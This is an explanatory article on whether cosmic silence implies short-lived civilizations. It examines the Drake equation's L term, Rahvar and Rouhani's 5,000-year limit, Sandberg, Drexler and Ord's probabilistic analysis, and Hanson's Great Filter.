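# Short-lived civilizations as an explanation of cosmic silence: the L term of the Drake equation

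## How a silent sky is turned into a limit on civilizations' lifetimes

The Drake equation estimates how many civilizations in the Milky Way are detectable at any one time. The American radio astronomer Frank Drake wrote it in 1961 as the agenda for a small meeting on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). It multiplies seven factors, the last of which, L, is the average number of years a civilization remains detectable. Nobody knows its value. Astronomers have listened for artificial radio signals since 1960 without confirming one, and they have found no other technosignature (detectable trace of technology), such as waste heat. The astrophysicist David Brin called this absence the Great Silence. Some researchers take it as evidence that L is small. In their view, civilizations arise fairly often but do not last, and ours may not either.

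*Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (Crawford, 2026) gives three reasons to expect other civilizations. Planets are common, life appeared early in Earth's history, and the average rocky planet in the galaxy is about 7 billion years old, compared with 4.5 billion for Earth. If technology usually takes as long to evolve as it did here, a typical civilization should have a head start of 2.5 billion years on ours. The conflict between this expectation and the Great Silence is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "Where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950.

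### The equation and its last factor

Drake's formula is

N = R* · fp · ne · fl · fi · fc · L

where N is the expected number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy at one time. The right-hand column gives the guesses that Drake and his guests made in 1961.

| Factor | Meaning | 1961 guess |
|---|---|---|
| R* | stars formed in the galaxy per year | 1 |
| fp | fraction of stars with planets | 0.2 to 0.5 |
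| ne | planets suitable for life, per star with planets | 1 to 5 |
| fl | fraction of those planets on which life appears | 1 |
| fi | fraction of living planets on which intelligence evolves | 1 |
| fc | fraction of intelligent species that develop detectable technology | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| L | years for which a civilization stays detectable | 1,000 to 100,000,000 |

N includes humanity, as *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) points out, so N = 1 means there are no other civilizations.

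In 1961 only R* had a reasonably well-known value, according to science journalist Nadia Drake's *How My Dad's Equation Sparked the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2014). Astronomers have since found that nearly every star has planets, which puts fp close to 1, and they have begun to narrow the estimates of ne. Earth is still the only example available for estimating fl, fi and fc.

Multiplying the first six factors gives the number of civilizations that become detectable per year. *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (Balbi and Ćirković, 2021) therefore shortens the equation to N = ΓL, where Γ is that rate. In the same way, a hospital ward that admits ten patients a day and keeps each for five days has fifty patients on average. If the galaxy produces one civilization a year and each stays detectable for 10,000 years, then 10,000 are detectable now,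 so at this rate N equals L.

Frank Drake himself used to equate N, the number of civilizations, with L, their lifetime in years, though this rounds the rate at which civilizations appear up to a convenient one a year. The 1961 guesses for the first six factors multiply to between 0.02 and 0.5 a year. Shermer's *Are We Alone in the Cosmos?* reports that the astronomer Carl Sagan later took an L of 10 million years and arrived at a million civilizations, which implies one new civilization every ten years. In Science News' anniversary interview, *The Drake Equation Turns 50*, Drake put R* at 10, fp at perhaps 0.8, ne at 3 and fl at 1, which gives 24 new living planets a year before intelligence is factored in.

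The claim that L dominates the Drake equation depends on optimism about the equation's fractions. They cannot exceed 1, and if they are not far below it, they affect N much less than L, which could be a decade or a billion years. But if life or intelligence almost never arises, fl or fi can reduce N by more than any plausible L could offset.

### The bomb and the first values of L

According to *Five Billion Years of Solitude* (Billings, 2013), L and fc caused the most vigorous argument at the 1961 meeting at the National Radio Astronomy Observatory in Green Bank, West Virginia. The physicist Philip Morrison had worked on the Manhattan Project and watched the first atomic bomb explode. Humanity had acquired radio telescopes and weapons of mass destruction at about the same time, and Morrison feared that other societies would also become detectable just as they became able to destroy themselves.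 He estimated that if the average civilization lasted only a decade, the galaxy would most likely hold a single communicating one at any time. Sagan answered that some might become stable and last hundreds of millions of years. Drake chose a value between these, 10,000 years, which implied about 10,000 civilizations. Otto Struve, the observatory's director, closed the meeting with a toast to L: "May it prove to be a very large number."

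The Cuban Missile Crisis came less than a year later. The historian Charbonneau (2024), in *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection*, argues that SETI scientists of the period projected their fears for Earth onto what they expected to find in space. An estimate from 1961 supports this argument. The German astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner put the average lifetime of a civilization at 6,500 years and blamed the fight for supremacy and the desire for an easy life, according to Universe Today's *Beyond "Fermi's Paradox" IX*. Bertolami (2025), in *On Bayesian inference considerations and other issues concerning Drake's equation of Astrosociobiology*, observes that climate risk has since replaced nuclear war in these discussions.

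Shermer tried to estimate L empirically from the lengths of 60 historical civilizations, which average 420 years. But none of the 60 could have sent a signal to another star, and when most of them fell, their successors kept the technology. The only relevant case is our own civilization, which has not ended yet. *Length of time such civilizations release detectable signals into space, L* (2015), a book chapter that reviews half a century of attempts to estimate L, concludes that researchers have little idea even how to go about it.

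### From silence to 5,000 years

All these estimates used a guess at L to calculate N. In *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, Rahvar and Rouhani (2026) instead infer a value of N from the silence and solve for L.

Their version of the equation starts from planets instead of newborn stars:

N = (number of Earth-like habitable planets) × f × L / (habitable span of a planet)

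Here f is the probability that a habitable planet ever produces a technological civilization, which they assume happens at most once per planet. The ratio of L to the habitable span is the share of a planet's habitable life during which someone is there to detect. Rahvar and Rouhani put in a million planets and a habitable span of 5 billion years, the latter from the Sun and Earth. They set f to 1, on the grounds that life began soon after Earth's crust cooled and that evolution tends toward complexity, so that an industrial species is only a matter of time. Then

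N = 1,000,000 × L / 5,000,000,000 = L / 5,000.

No one has detected a second civilization. If we take this to mean that N is at most 1, counting us, then L is at most about 5,000 years.

The arithmetic is sound, and the resulting limit is the inverse of the assumed birth rate. If a civilization appears somewhere in the galaxy every 5,000 years, and each must be gone before the next appears, then none can last longer than 5,000 years. Any change to the assumed birth rate therefore changes the limit in inverse proportion.

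| Habitable planets | f | Longest average L with N ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 | 500 years |
| 1 million | 1 | 5,000 years |
| 250,000 | 1 | 20,000 years |
| 100,000 | 1 | 50,000 years |
| 1 million | 0.01 | 500,000 years |
| 1 million | 0.000001 | 5 billion years |

The first four rows fall within the range Rahvar and Rouhani call plausible, 100,000 to 10 million planets. The estimate they draw on centers on 250,000. Across that range, the limit changes by a factor of a hundred even if f stays the same. The last two rows follow astrophysicist Ethan Siegel's reply for Big Think (2026), which points out that if f is low, civilizations could last billions of years without contradicting the silence.

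Siegel also cites a much higher count of potentially habitable planets, between 300 million and 10 billion, based on a looser definition that includes rocky worlds where water could be liquid under an Earth-like atmosphere. With f still at 1, the limit on L would fall to 17 years for the lower count and six months for the higher one. Drake's shortcut gives a limit of one year, because it assumes one new civilization a year and N is at most 1. Earth has been leaking radio since the 1940s, which is already longer than all three limits. One civilization can outlast the average, but nobody seriously proposes six months as a value for L, so either the assumed birth rate or the requirement that N be at most 1 must be wrong.

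That demand is stricter than it looks, because N is an average and the actual number of civilizations varies around it. If the number of others follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of rare independent events, an average of one leaves a 37 percent chance that there are none. The average has to reach three before that chance falls to 5 percent. By that more usual standard, the limit is 15,000 years, even if searchers would certainly have noticed a neighbor.

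Rahvar and Rouhani concede that another civilization might exist in the galaxy without ever making contact with us. With two civilizations in a galactic disk 30,000 light-years in radius, they put the typical separation at about 20,000 light-years, a trip of some 200,000 years at a tenth of the speed of light. A radio signal can take 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. They accept that lifetimes between about 5,000 and 100,000 years also fit the silence, because civilizations could follow one another, or even overlap, and die out before making contact. On their optimistic assumptions, the absence of evidence becomes hard to explain only if lifetimes are well beyond 100,000 years. This loosens the limit twentyfold without changing any of the inputs. They stress that all their conclusions depend on specific assumptions, so they call them "constraints rather than predictions".

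The concession is right for visits and conversations, but a short life doesn't prevent a civilization from being overheard. Balbi and Ćirković point out that a signal from R light-years away is detectable today only if its source was transmitting R years ago. A civilization 20,000 light-years away that broadcast for only 5,000 years would be detectable now if it was broadcasting 20,000 years ago, even if it has since gone extinct. Universe Today describes a 2018 study by Claudio Grimaldi, Frank Drake and colleagues that likewise concluded that signals now reaching Earth may come from senders long dead. The condition also counts against Rahvar and Rouhani's claim that radio searches have access to everything that happened in the galaxy over the past 100,000 years, because astronomers see only one moment at each distance. A civilization 1,000 light-years away that fell silent 5,000 years ago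 can't be detected, because its last broadcast passed Earth 4,000 years ago.

A better explanation for unnoticed neighbors is that they are too far away for present equipment to detect. Crawford assumes the most generous Drake equation possible, with one new civilization a year, and an L of 1,000 years. A thousand civilizations would then exist today (N = 1,000), but only about one star in 100 million would have one, and the nearest would probably be several thousand light-years away, plausibly beyond the range of current searches.

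Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, quantify the same objection. They estimate the probability that a signal from within some detection radius has reached Earth during the roughly 65 years in which anyone could receive it, rather than estimating N for the whole galaxy. Leakage as faint as Earth's is detectable from a few light-years away at best, and they regard a radius of hundreds of light-years as generous. Across a wide range of assumptions, and with habitable planets common, the median probability of contact stays below 0.42. It falls below 0.06 if planets generally need about 4.5 billion years to produce a space-age civilization, as Earth did. The exact medians depend on the ranges from which they drew their inputs, but regardless of those ranges, the silence covers only a small neighborhood and a short time. Concluding that N is at most 1 because no one has been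 heard assumes that the silence covers the whole galaxy.

### Time detectable and time alive

Any limit on L would apply to how long civilizations can be detected, and a civilization can become undetectable without coming to any harm. Nadia Drake notes that Earth is already becoming harder to detect, since newer communication technologies leak fewer strong signals into space. Earth might be detectable for only about a century to a civilization with equipment like ours. One with far better receivers could detect it for longer, so Earth's contribution to L depends on the searcher's equipment.

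Civilizations may also collapse and recover repeatedly. In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) simulated ten possible futures for humanity over 1,000 years, running each 200 times. In their model, a society uses up a stock of resources at a fixed yearly rate. It collapses when the stock runs out or when a random yearly draw produces a catastrophe, then lies dormant for some decades before restarting with part of its original stock. Blanco and colleagues count the society as detectable whenever it has resources left, and they call the active share of the whole period its duty cycle.

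| Scenario | Kind of society | Share of 1,000 years active |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Age | egalitarian, abundant resources | 1.00 |
| Out of Eden | in harmony with nature and machines | 1.00 |
| Transhumanism | post-biological | 0.99 |
| Deus Ex Machina | aggressive technological expansion | 0.91 |
| Ouroboros | repeated collapse and regrowth | 0.87 |
| Restoration | rebuilding after an earlier collapse | 0.57 |
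| Living with the Land | low-impact, ecologically constrained | 0.38 |

The other three scenarios are an authoritarian state short of resources, a deregulated free-for-all and a high-risk technological society. They fall between the same extremes and collapse in every run.

The bottom row of the table shows how such numbers are calculated. The society in that row, Living with the Land, starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it runs out after 240 years. It lies dormant for 100 years, restarts with a tenth of its original stock, and uses that up in 24 years. This cycle repeats until year 1,000, by which time the society has been active for 384 years, or 0.38 of the total. The result follows directly from the inputs, which Blanco and colleagues say they did not derive from observation. Some inputs are odd, such as this low-impact society's depletion rate, which is the highest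 of the ten.

The suggestion that the Great Silence may reflect many intermittent civilizations, rather than a shortage of intelligent life, is a weak explanation. If 10,000 civilizations existed, each active only 38 percent of the time, 3,800 would still be active now. Intermittency therefore reduces the number by a factor of less than three, which hardly matters in an equation whose other terms are uncertain by factors of thousands or more.

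Intermittency matters more when a limit on L is read as a limit on survival. Blanco and colleagues propose replacing L with an effective value, the duty cycle multiplied by a civilization's total lifespan. In their Living with the Land scenario, when run beyond its first millennium, civilization settles into 24 active years in every 124. It would take about 25,000 years to accumulate its first 5,000 detectable years, so even Rahvar and Rouhani's strictest limit of 5,000 years would allow such a society to exist about five times that long.

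Technology can also outlast its makers and even their star, as *The Case for Technosignatures* (Wright, Haqq-Misra and colleagues, 2022) points out. Balbi and Ćirković argue that the duration of a technosignature is almost entirely separable from the age of the civilization behind it. But for signals that need a continuing supply of energy, such as radio beacons, Balbi and Grimaldi's *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) expects long-lived examples to be rarer than short-lived ones. Passive remains need no upkeep. According to figures collected by Blanco and colleagues, the refrigerant CFC-12 stays in Earth's atmosphere for about 140 years, abandoned satellites in high orbits could last tens of thousands of years, and the industrial gas tetrafluoromethane persists for around 50,000 years. A civilization that died after 300 years of industry could therefore have an L of 300 years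 for its radio signals and 50,000 years for its air pollution. Decades of radio searches bear only on the radio lifetime, and the space telescopes that Blanco and colleagues say could look for such gases, including the Habitable Worlds Observatory, are still concepts under study.

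## Whether silence points to short lifetimes or to rare life

Even if the silence covered the whole galaxy, so that N could be at most 1, it would limit only the product of L and Γ, the birth rate of civilizations. How far we should lower our estimate of L would then depend on how well we knew Γ beforehand.

### A toy case

Suppose we know only that L lies between 100 years and 10 billion years. A log-uniform prior gives each factor of ten in that range the same probability before we consider the evidence, so the median is 1 million years. We then get the posterior, the updated probabilities, by discarding every combination of rate and lifetime that makes N larger than 1.

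If we know that a civilization arises every 1,000 years, the silence rules out every L above 1,000 years. The remaining values run from 100 to 1,000 years, with a median of about 316. If we don't know the rate either and treat it as log-uniform from 10^-50 to 10^-3 a year, most of the possible rates are so low that N stays far below 1 even if civilizations last 10 billion years. The silence then excludes only 6.5 percent of the combinations of rate and L, and lowers the median L to about 670,000 years.

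| Civilizations arising per year | Median L after silence | Fall in median L | Fall in median rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3, known exactly | 316 years | 3,200-fold | none |
| 10^-10 to 10^-3 | 24,000 years | 41-fold | 16-fold |
| 10^-20 to 10^-3 | 290,000 years | 3.5-fold | 34-fold |
| 10^-50 to 10^-3 | 670,000 years | 1.5-fold | 34-fold |

In the second row, the rate is uncertain by seven orders of magnitude and L by eight, and L falls more. If both were uncertain by eight, both would fall 23-fold. If the rate were more uncertain than that, it would fall more than L. Inferring short lifetimes from silence therefore requires knowing the rate at which civilizations arise more precisely than how long they last. Rahvar and Rouhani got their figure of 5,000 years by fixing the rate, as in the first row.

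### The same argument with realistic ranges

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, applied this reasoning to the full Drake equation. They argue that the paradox comes from multiplying best guesses as if they were known values. They illustrate this with an invented example in which nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star has a civilization. Each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2, so the best guess for each is 0.1, and the product of the nine guesses is one in a billion. If that were the true chance, a galaxy of 100 billion stars would have 100 civilizations on average, and the chance that it had none would be 3.7 × 10^-44.

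If we instead draw each factor at random from its range, 21 percent of the simulated galaxies are empty. The average is still 100 civilizations, but only because a minority of galaxies are very crowded. Half of the draws give an expected number below about 9, because a few low factors can make the whole product small.

For the real equation, Sandberg and colleagues chose these ranges, all log-uniform except the one for fl.

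| Factor | Range |
|---|---|
| R*, stars formed per year | 1 to 100 |
| fp, fraction of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| ne, habitable planets per such star | 0.1 to 1 |
| fl, fraction of those on which life appears | calculated from a rate (see below) |
| fi, fraction of those with intelligence | 0.001 to 1 |
| fc, fraction of those that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
| L, years detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

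To get fl, they treat the origin of life as a chemical accident that happens at some rate λ per unit of volume and time. If a planet has a volume V of suitable material for a time t, the expected number of origins is λVt, and the chance of at least one is

fl = 1 − e^(−λVt).

The time t could be from 10 million to 10 billion years, an uncertainty of three orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The volume V could be an ocean or a thin film near a hot spring, which adds 20 or more orders of magnitude. The rate λ is by far the least certain. If life needed a long chain of molecules to form in the right order by chance, the waiting time would grow exponentially with the chain's length, so a modest uncertainty about the length would become an enormous one about the rate. Sandberg and colleagues use a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) for λVt, with a median of one origin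 per planet and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

Multiplying the medians of all the factors gives an N of about 2,000 civilizations. Using the full distributions gives an average N of 27 million but a median of 0.32, with a 52 percent chance that N is below 1. There is a 38 percent chance that N is below 10^-10, which would probably leave us alone in the observable universe.

N is an expected number of civilizations, so it can be below 1 even though we exist. *A probabilistic analysis of the Fermi paradox* (Prantzos 2020) explains such a value as the fraction of time that the galaxy has a civilization. If one appears every 10 million years and lasts 2 million, each would end before the next appeared, and the galaxy would have a civilization for a fifth of the time, giving an N of 0.2.

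Sandberg and colleagues also ran a version of the calculation that doesn't depend on their own ranges. They collected published estimates of each factor and combined them at random. These combinations give a 30 percent chance that N is below 1, although 64 percent of the published estimates of N itself are above 100.

### How much each kind of silence proves

So far the model includes no evidence from searches. Sandberg and colleagues then update it in four ways, each based on a different interpretation of what we have failed to see.

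| Evidence | Chance that N < 1 | Median fl | Median L (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 0.64 | 1,000,000 |
| No civilization at 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 0.09 | 860,000 |
| None within 59 light-years | 57% | 3 × 10^-6 | 450,000 |
| No galaxy-wide engineering in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 4 × 10^-19 | 900,000 |
| No interstellar settlement has reached us | 99.6% | 3 × 10^-38 | 1,000,000 |

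The median fl falls by a factor of between 7 and about 10^37, while the median L falls by a factor of little more than 2 at most. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is "only very weak evidence" about whether we will soon go extinct, and that it mainly raises the probability that life is rare.

The fall in the median fl makes the evidence look stronger than it is. About half of the prior puts fl close to 1, and the other half spreads over dozens of orders of magnitude below that. The median lies at the boundary between the two halves, so even slight evidence against a crowded galaxy lowers it sharply. The first column is a better measure of what the searches have shown. Finding no civilization around a thousand stars changes it by one percentage point, because such a sample provides little evidence against any galaxy with fewer than hundreds of millions of civilizations. If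 one star in 1,000 had a civilization, or 300 million of the galaxy's 300 billion stars, the sample would still miss them all 37 percent of the time.

The absence of settlement is much stronger evidence, because it concerns every civilization that ever arose, including those that have vanished. Most estimates of the time needed to settle the galaxy are around 10 million years, a thousandth of its age. If every civilization that had enough time would have reached us, then probably no more than about one has arisen in 10 billion years, and N is almost certainly below 1 whatever the value of L. In his FAQ on the paper, Sandberg argues that the absence of settlement would still justify a massive update even if 99 percent of civilizations stayed at home.

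But this row can't show that rare life is a better explanation than short lifetimes. The settlement formula contains N divided by L, which is the birth rate, so L cancels and changing it could not have moved the formula's median. The formula also assumes that civilizations live long enough to spread, whereas in the short-lifetime explanation they die first.

That explanation has a different weakness in that it allows almost no exceptions. Sandberg and colleagues point out that if 99 percent of civilizations destroyed themselves, the remaining 1 percent would still leave a paradox. Crawford shows that if one new civilization appeared each year, about 10 billion would have arisen over the galaxy's history, around roughly a tenth of all stars. Nearly all of them would have had to die or stay at home. Crawford considers it more likely that one or more of the biological factors is very small.

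Some of the formulas in the paper contain errors. For the second search, the paper gives the chance of finding no civilization within range as 1 − e^(−x), where x is the expected number there. That is the chance of finding at least one, and the correct formula is e^(−x). The reported results move in the right direction, so this is probably a misprint. The software company Lumina, which rebuilt the model, noticed that the printed formula for galaxy-wide engineering doesn't depend on N, although a supplement has a more plausible version. Lumina could not reproduce the settlement result. The printed settlement formula could not produce it either, since it never gives a probability below two-thirds for an unsettled galaxy, and so could raise 52 percent to 62 at most. The 99.6 percent therefore depends on the simpler argument about the galaxy's age and on the assumption that civilizations spread.

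### Objections to the range for the origin of life

Lumina's version gives a 48 percent chance that N is below 1, compared with 52 percent in the original, and the company could not explain the difference. Lumina appears to have read a standard deviation of 50 in natural logarithms instead of powers of ten. Half of its values for the number of origins per planet lie between 2 × 10^-15 and 4 × 10^14, which implies a standard deviation of about 22 orders of magnitude, the equivalent of 50 in natural logarithms. With 50 orders of magnitude, the model does give 52 percent. It is reassuring that more than halving the spread barely changes the answer.

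Changing the kind of distribution matters more. Lumina considers the range implausibly wide and notes that it makes fl behave almost like a coin toss, with life on nearly every habitable planet or on almost none. When Lumina replaced the range with a fixed value of 16 percent, the chance that N is below 1 fell to 17 percent. It fell to 10 percent when every habitable planet was assumed to have life. An all-or-nothing prior has some independent support. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) describes an argument by Kipping and Lewis that the cosmos is probably either crowded or empty, because anything in between would require a delicate balance.

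Forum critics have gone further, and their broadest complaint is that the method is biased toward empty galaxies. The fractions in the Drake equation can't exceed 1 but can be arbitrarily close to 0, so added uncertainty mostly adds very low values. Even the discovery of another possible chemical route to life could lower the estimate, by giving researchers more to be uncertain about. This is a fair objection to widening ranges automatically, but it doesn't show that fl is high. Showing that would require evidence for a lower limit on fl.

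The critics also reject the protein-folding analogy that Sandberg and colleagues use to justify such a wide range, because early life may have relied on unknown catalysts that sped up its chemistry. They add that several of the lowest published estimates in the paper's survey don't match their sources. One re-estimate puts fl between 0.01 and 1 and is also more optimistic about habitable worlds, detectability and L. With these values, the chance of an empty galaxy falls to 6 percent, and the chance of an empty universe to practically zero.

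That lower limit of 0.01 rests mainly on how early life appeared on Earth. The astronomers Lineweaver and Davis calculated in 2002, with 95 percent confidence, that life arises on at least 13 percent of Earth-like planets that are old enough. But they started by assuming that every probability between 0 and 1 was equally likely, which gives only a one-in-a-thousand chance that life arises on fewer than one planet in a thousand. Life's early start changes the odds by less than a factor of two, so most of their confidence came from that assumption. Sandberg and colleagues add that the early start may be a selection effect, since planets where life began too late would have no observers.

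Even if the critics' estimates are right, the silence is not much of a paradox. Their median is about 10,000 civilizations, which Prantzos's formula for typical distances would put some 1,500 light-years apart. Present searches could easily miss civilizations that far away.

The critics' case bears more directly on L. Sandberg and colleagues say their conclusion can fail if the past factors are uncertain by less than about seven orders of magnitude, or if fc is extremely uncertain. In the critics' version, fl and fi together span six orders of magnitude. If we keep the original ranges but set fl to 1 and require N to be below 1, the median L drops from a million years to roughly 500. So anyone confident that life starts easily has a much better reason to read a silent galaxy as a sign of short lifetimes, and finding life elsewhere would strengthen that reason.

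Forum readers also disagreed about whether Sandberg and colleagues had dissolved the Fermi paradox. Some objected that "Where is everybody?" remains unanswered, since the model doesn't identify which factor is tiny in our universe, and it could still be how long civilizations last. Others replied that a paradox needs a conflict between expectation and observation, and that stating the uncertainty honestly removes the expectation. Both points are correct, because the model makes an empty galaxy unsurprising but doesn't explain why it would be empty.

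Prantzos calls L the most important factor, which is compatible with this approach. A civilization's lifetime determines how far it can travel or be heard, so the volume it can influence grows with the cube of L until that volume outgrows the thickness of the galactic disk. L is therefore decisive for whether two civilizations ever meet, but whether silence is most informative about L depends on how uncertain the other factors are.

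### What 65 years of listening can exclude

All of these updates assume that the searchers would have noticed a civilization within their sample, but real searches could miss one. *Dual-Backend Multibeam Position Switching Targeted SETI Observations toward Nearby Active Planet-Hosting Systems* (2025), which reports a search with the Chinese radio telescope FAST, separates the fraction of planetary systems with transmitters from the chance that a given transmitter was on during the observation, in the right frequency band and above the minimum detectable power. Finding nothing limits only the product of the two. If a search would detect only one transmitter in 1,000, it would still find nothing 90 percent of the time even if every one of its 100 target stars had a transmitter.

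Grimaldi (2023), in *Inferring the rate of technosignatures from 60 yr of nondetection*, cites a well-known comparison of the search space to Earth's oceans. On that scale, the first 50 years of searching sampled 1.6 cups of water, which a later estimate raised to a small swimming pool. He also calculates that if no artificial signal crossed Earth during 60 years of searching, the galaxy produces fewer than about one to five new signals per century, depending on the prior.

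This limit applies only to the birth rate. Grimaldi assumes that Earth is now in a gap between signals and asks how long the gap has lasted. That depends on how often new signals arrive, and their average duration cancels out. When he includes duration, a 60-year gap still has a 20 percent probability under his least optimistic prior if signals last 16,600 years on average. Six decades of complete silence would therefore be compatible with lifetimes several times as long as recorded history.

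Alternatively, signals may have reached Earth without anyone noticing. In *Undetected Past Contacts with Technological Species*, Grimaldi (2026) calculates how many signals we must have missed in 65 years for there to be a 95 percent chance that at least one is detectable now. If the search extends only to about 1,000 light-years, we must have missed around 10,000 long-lived signals, or one every two days. The number falls below one a year only if the search reaches about 12,000 light-years. Across the whole galaxy, five missed signals are enough. The calculation assumes that transmitters are spread through the galaxy like stars and appear at a steady rate. Fewer missed signals would fit a nearby source only if almost all transmitters were clustered around Earth or had appeared within roughly the last thousand years. This makes it hard to believe that we have overlooked many nearby civilizations,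 but it leaves room for a few distant ones.

Spahn and Teufl's simulation partly tests the claim that silence is mostly evidence about the origin of life, because it varies both the lifetimes of civilizations and the pace of evolution. They drew 100,000 combinations at random and kept those with at most a 5 percent chance of contact so far. In these, life tends to take more than a billion years to appear and to become intelligent, and civilizations tend to be short-lived. Both explanations remain possible because the simulation's ranges are narrow. The time for life to appear varies by only four orders of magnitude, and the detectable period by three, from 10 to 10,000 years. Even so, in some of the combinations that fit the silence, civilizations stay detectable for an average of 10,000 years, the longest the simulation allowed.

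## What the silence says about human survival

The best-known argument from the silence to human extinction does not use L. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, starts from the fact that nobody has settled Earth or visibly rebuilt the stars and galaxies around us. Among the billion trillion stars whose history we could have noticed, apparently none has produced a civilization that spread that far. Hanson calls whatever stops nearly all dead matter from becoming a lasting, expanding civilization the Great Filter, and divides the path into nine steps:

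1. the right star system
2. a molecule that reproduces, such as RNA
3. simple single-celled life
4. complex single-celled life
5. sexual reproduction
6. multicellular life
7. tool-using animals with big brains
8. our present stage
9. a colonization explosion

At least one step toward interstellar colonization must be far less likely than it looks. If the steps up to our own stage were easy, the last one, which we have yet to take, must be extremely hard. The Great Filter is called early if it lies mostly behind us and late if it lies mostly ahead. A late filter need not kill anyone. Hanson notes that if travel between the stars is impossible, we could have good chances of surviving but little prospect of leaving the solar system.

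### Hanson's case for an early filter

Hanson thinks most of the filter probably lies in the evolution of life and intelligence, because we understand those steps least. We can't infer much about their difficulty from the fact that life on Earth got through them in reasonable time. Hanson imagines someone with one hour to pick five locks, which would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare cases where all five open in time, the last two take about 14 minutes each on average, although one is ten times harder than the other. When a series of steps is completed within a deadline, the hard ones take about the same time regardless of their difficulty, so they are roughly evenly spaced. Hanson sees roughly that pattern in the fossil record.

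Hanson counts about nine hard biological steps, which differ somewhat from the list above, and adds two others: getting a suitable planet and not destroying ourselves. If each has a 1 percent chance, the chance of passing them all is 10^-22. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026) point out in *The Great Filter* that the observable universe has about 10^22 stars. Hanson's illustration gives humanity a 1 percent chance of not destroying itself, even with most of the filter behind us. But that figure comes from dividing the filter evenly. If the other ten steps each had a chance of one in 160 instead of one in 100, they would account for the whole filter, and none of it would lie ahead of us.

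The biology behind the hard steps is in dispute. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) examine the five most popular candidates: life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. Each seems to have arisen only once, which is the main reason for thinking it improbable. But the first species to make such a step may have taken the available niche and kept others out, or others may have made the same step and died out without a trace. For instance, biologists long thought that complex cells had acquired photosynthetic organelles directly from free-living bacteria only once. Then they recognized that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done it separately, around 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion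 years earlier, we would probably never have learned of them.

Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, but they present their case as an argument against the Great Filter. By Hanson's logic it could have the opposite effect, because if the past steps were easier, more of the filter lies ahead. They also report that most SETI practitioners find the silence unsurprising after so little searching. This explains the lack of radio signals well but is a weaker answer to Hanson, because an expanding civilization should have become obvious without a search, as Wilman and colleagues reply to the same objection.

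### How reliable a late filter must be

Hanson's last step is a probability, whereas L is an average duration. He points out that the Drake equation uses the chance of reaching the next stage for every step up to ours, then switches to the expected time until a civilization disappears, on the assumption that it never returns.

The average L can be very different from the lifespan of a typical civilization. Suppose that 99 percent of civilizations last 200 years and 1 percent last a billion. The average L is then 10 million years, even though almost every civilization dies after two centuries. For the average to be as low as 5,000 years, Rahvar and Rouhani's limit, only about one civilization in 200,000 could last a billion years. A short average L therefore requires a cause of death that almost no civilization escapes.

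Hanson's version is even more demanding because it covers the whole observable universe. He considers it possible, though unlikely, that only one world in a million at our stage survives nuclear war and ecological collapse. That would account for 6 of the 22 factors of ten in his illustration and leave 16 unexplained. He also doubts some astronomers' suggestion that advanced societies outgrow their urge to expand. All of them would have to do so very reliably, and he finds no reason to expect that.

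In *Where Are They?* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies the same test to possible catastrophes. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are poor candidates for a late filter because some civilizations would escape them by luck. A collapse followed by recovery doesn't qualify either, since a delay of a thousand years is trivial on planets billions of years older than ours. He thinks the most plausible candidate is a technology that virtually every advanced civilization discovers and that almost always leads to disaster.

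The physician John Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, argues that such reliability is easier to achieve than it sounds. In his model, E people or groups could each end civilization, and each does so with probability P in any year. The chance that civilization is still communicating after y years is

C = (1 − P)^(E × y),

and the median lifetime is about 0.7 / (E × P) years. Sotos imagines a million hospital workers who routinely engineer viruses to treat cancer. If each had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of ending civilization, the median lifetime would be 700 years. Half of all civilizations would survive each 700-year period, so after 80 such periods, or 56,000 years, only one in 10^24 would remain. A modest risk can thus produce an enormous filter if it never lets up.

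Sotos concedes that E and P are unlikely to stay constant, and that a civilization on several planets needs a separate calculation for each. The second point damages his argument more. Suppose each settled world has the same risk as in his example, about 0.1 percent a year, and founds a new one every 500 years on average. The standard mathematics of branching populations then gives a civilization that has begun to spread an even chance of never dying out, although every world in it eventually fails. Sotos replies that civilizations will master biotechnology before they can settle other stars. But at his rate, 37 percent of them would still be alive after 1,000 years. For only one in 10^24 to survive, each would have to stay on a single planet for 56,000 years.

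The model also gives every civilization the same risk. Sotos argues that variation in P would only shorten lifetimes. This is true of variation among people within one civilization, but variation between civilizations has the opposite effect. If one civilization in a thousand had a hundredth of the usual risk, about one in 1,750 of all civilizations would survive the 56,000 years.

### Why Bostrom hopes that Mars is lifeless

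If life began independently on Mars, then it has begun twice in one solar system and must be common in the galaxy. The origin of life could then not be the early filter, and a late filter would be more likely. Bostrom therefore hopes that space probes will find only "dead rocks and lifeless sands". More complex life would be worse news because it would rule out more of the early steps, and a fossil vertebrate would rule out nearly every biological one. Microbes would still leave the origin of complex cells, which took some 1.8 billion years on Earth, as a possible early filter. Hanson notes that we would learn little from microbes that shared an ancestor with life on Earth, because life may have traveled from one planet to the other.

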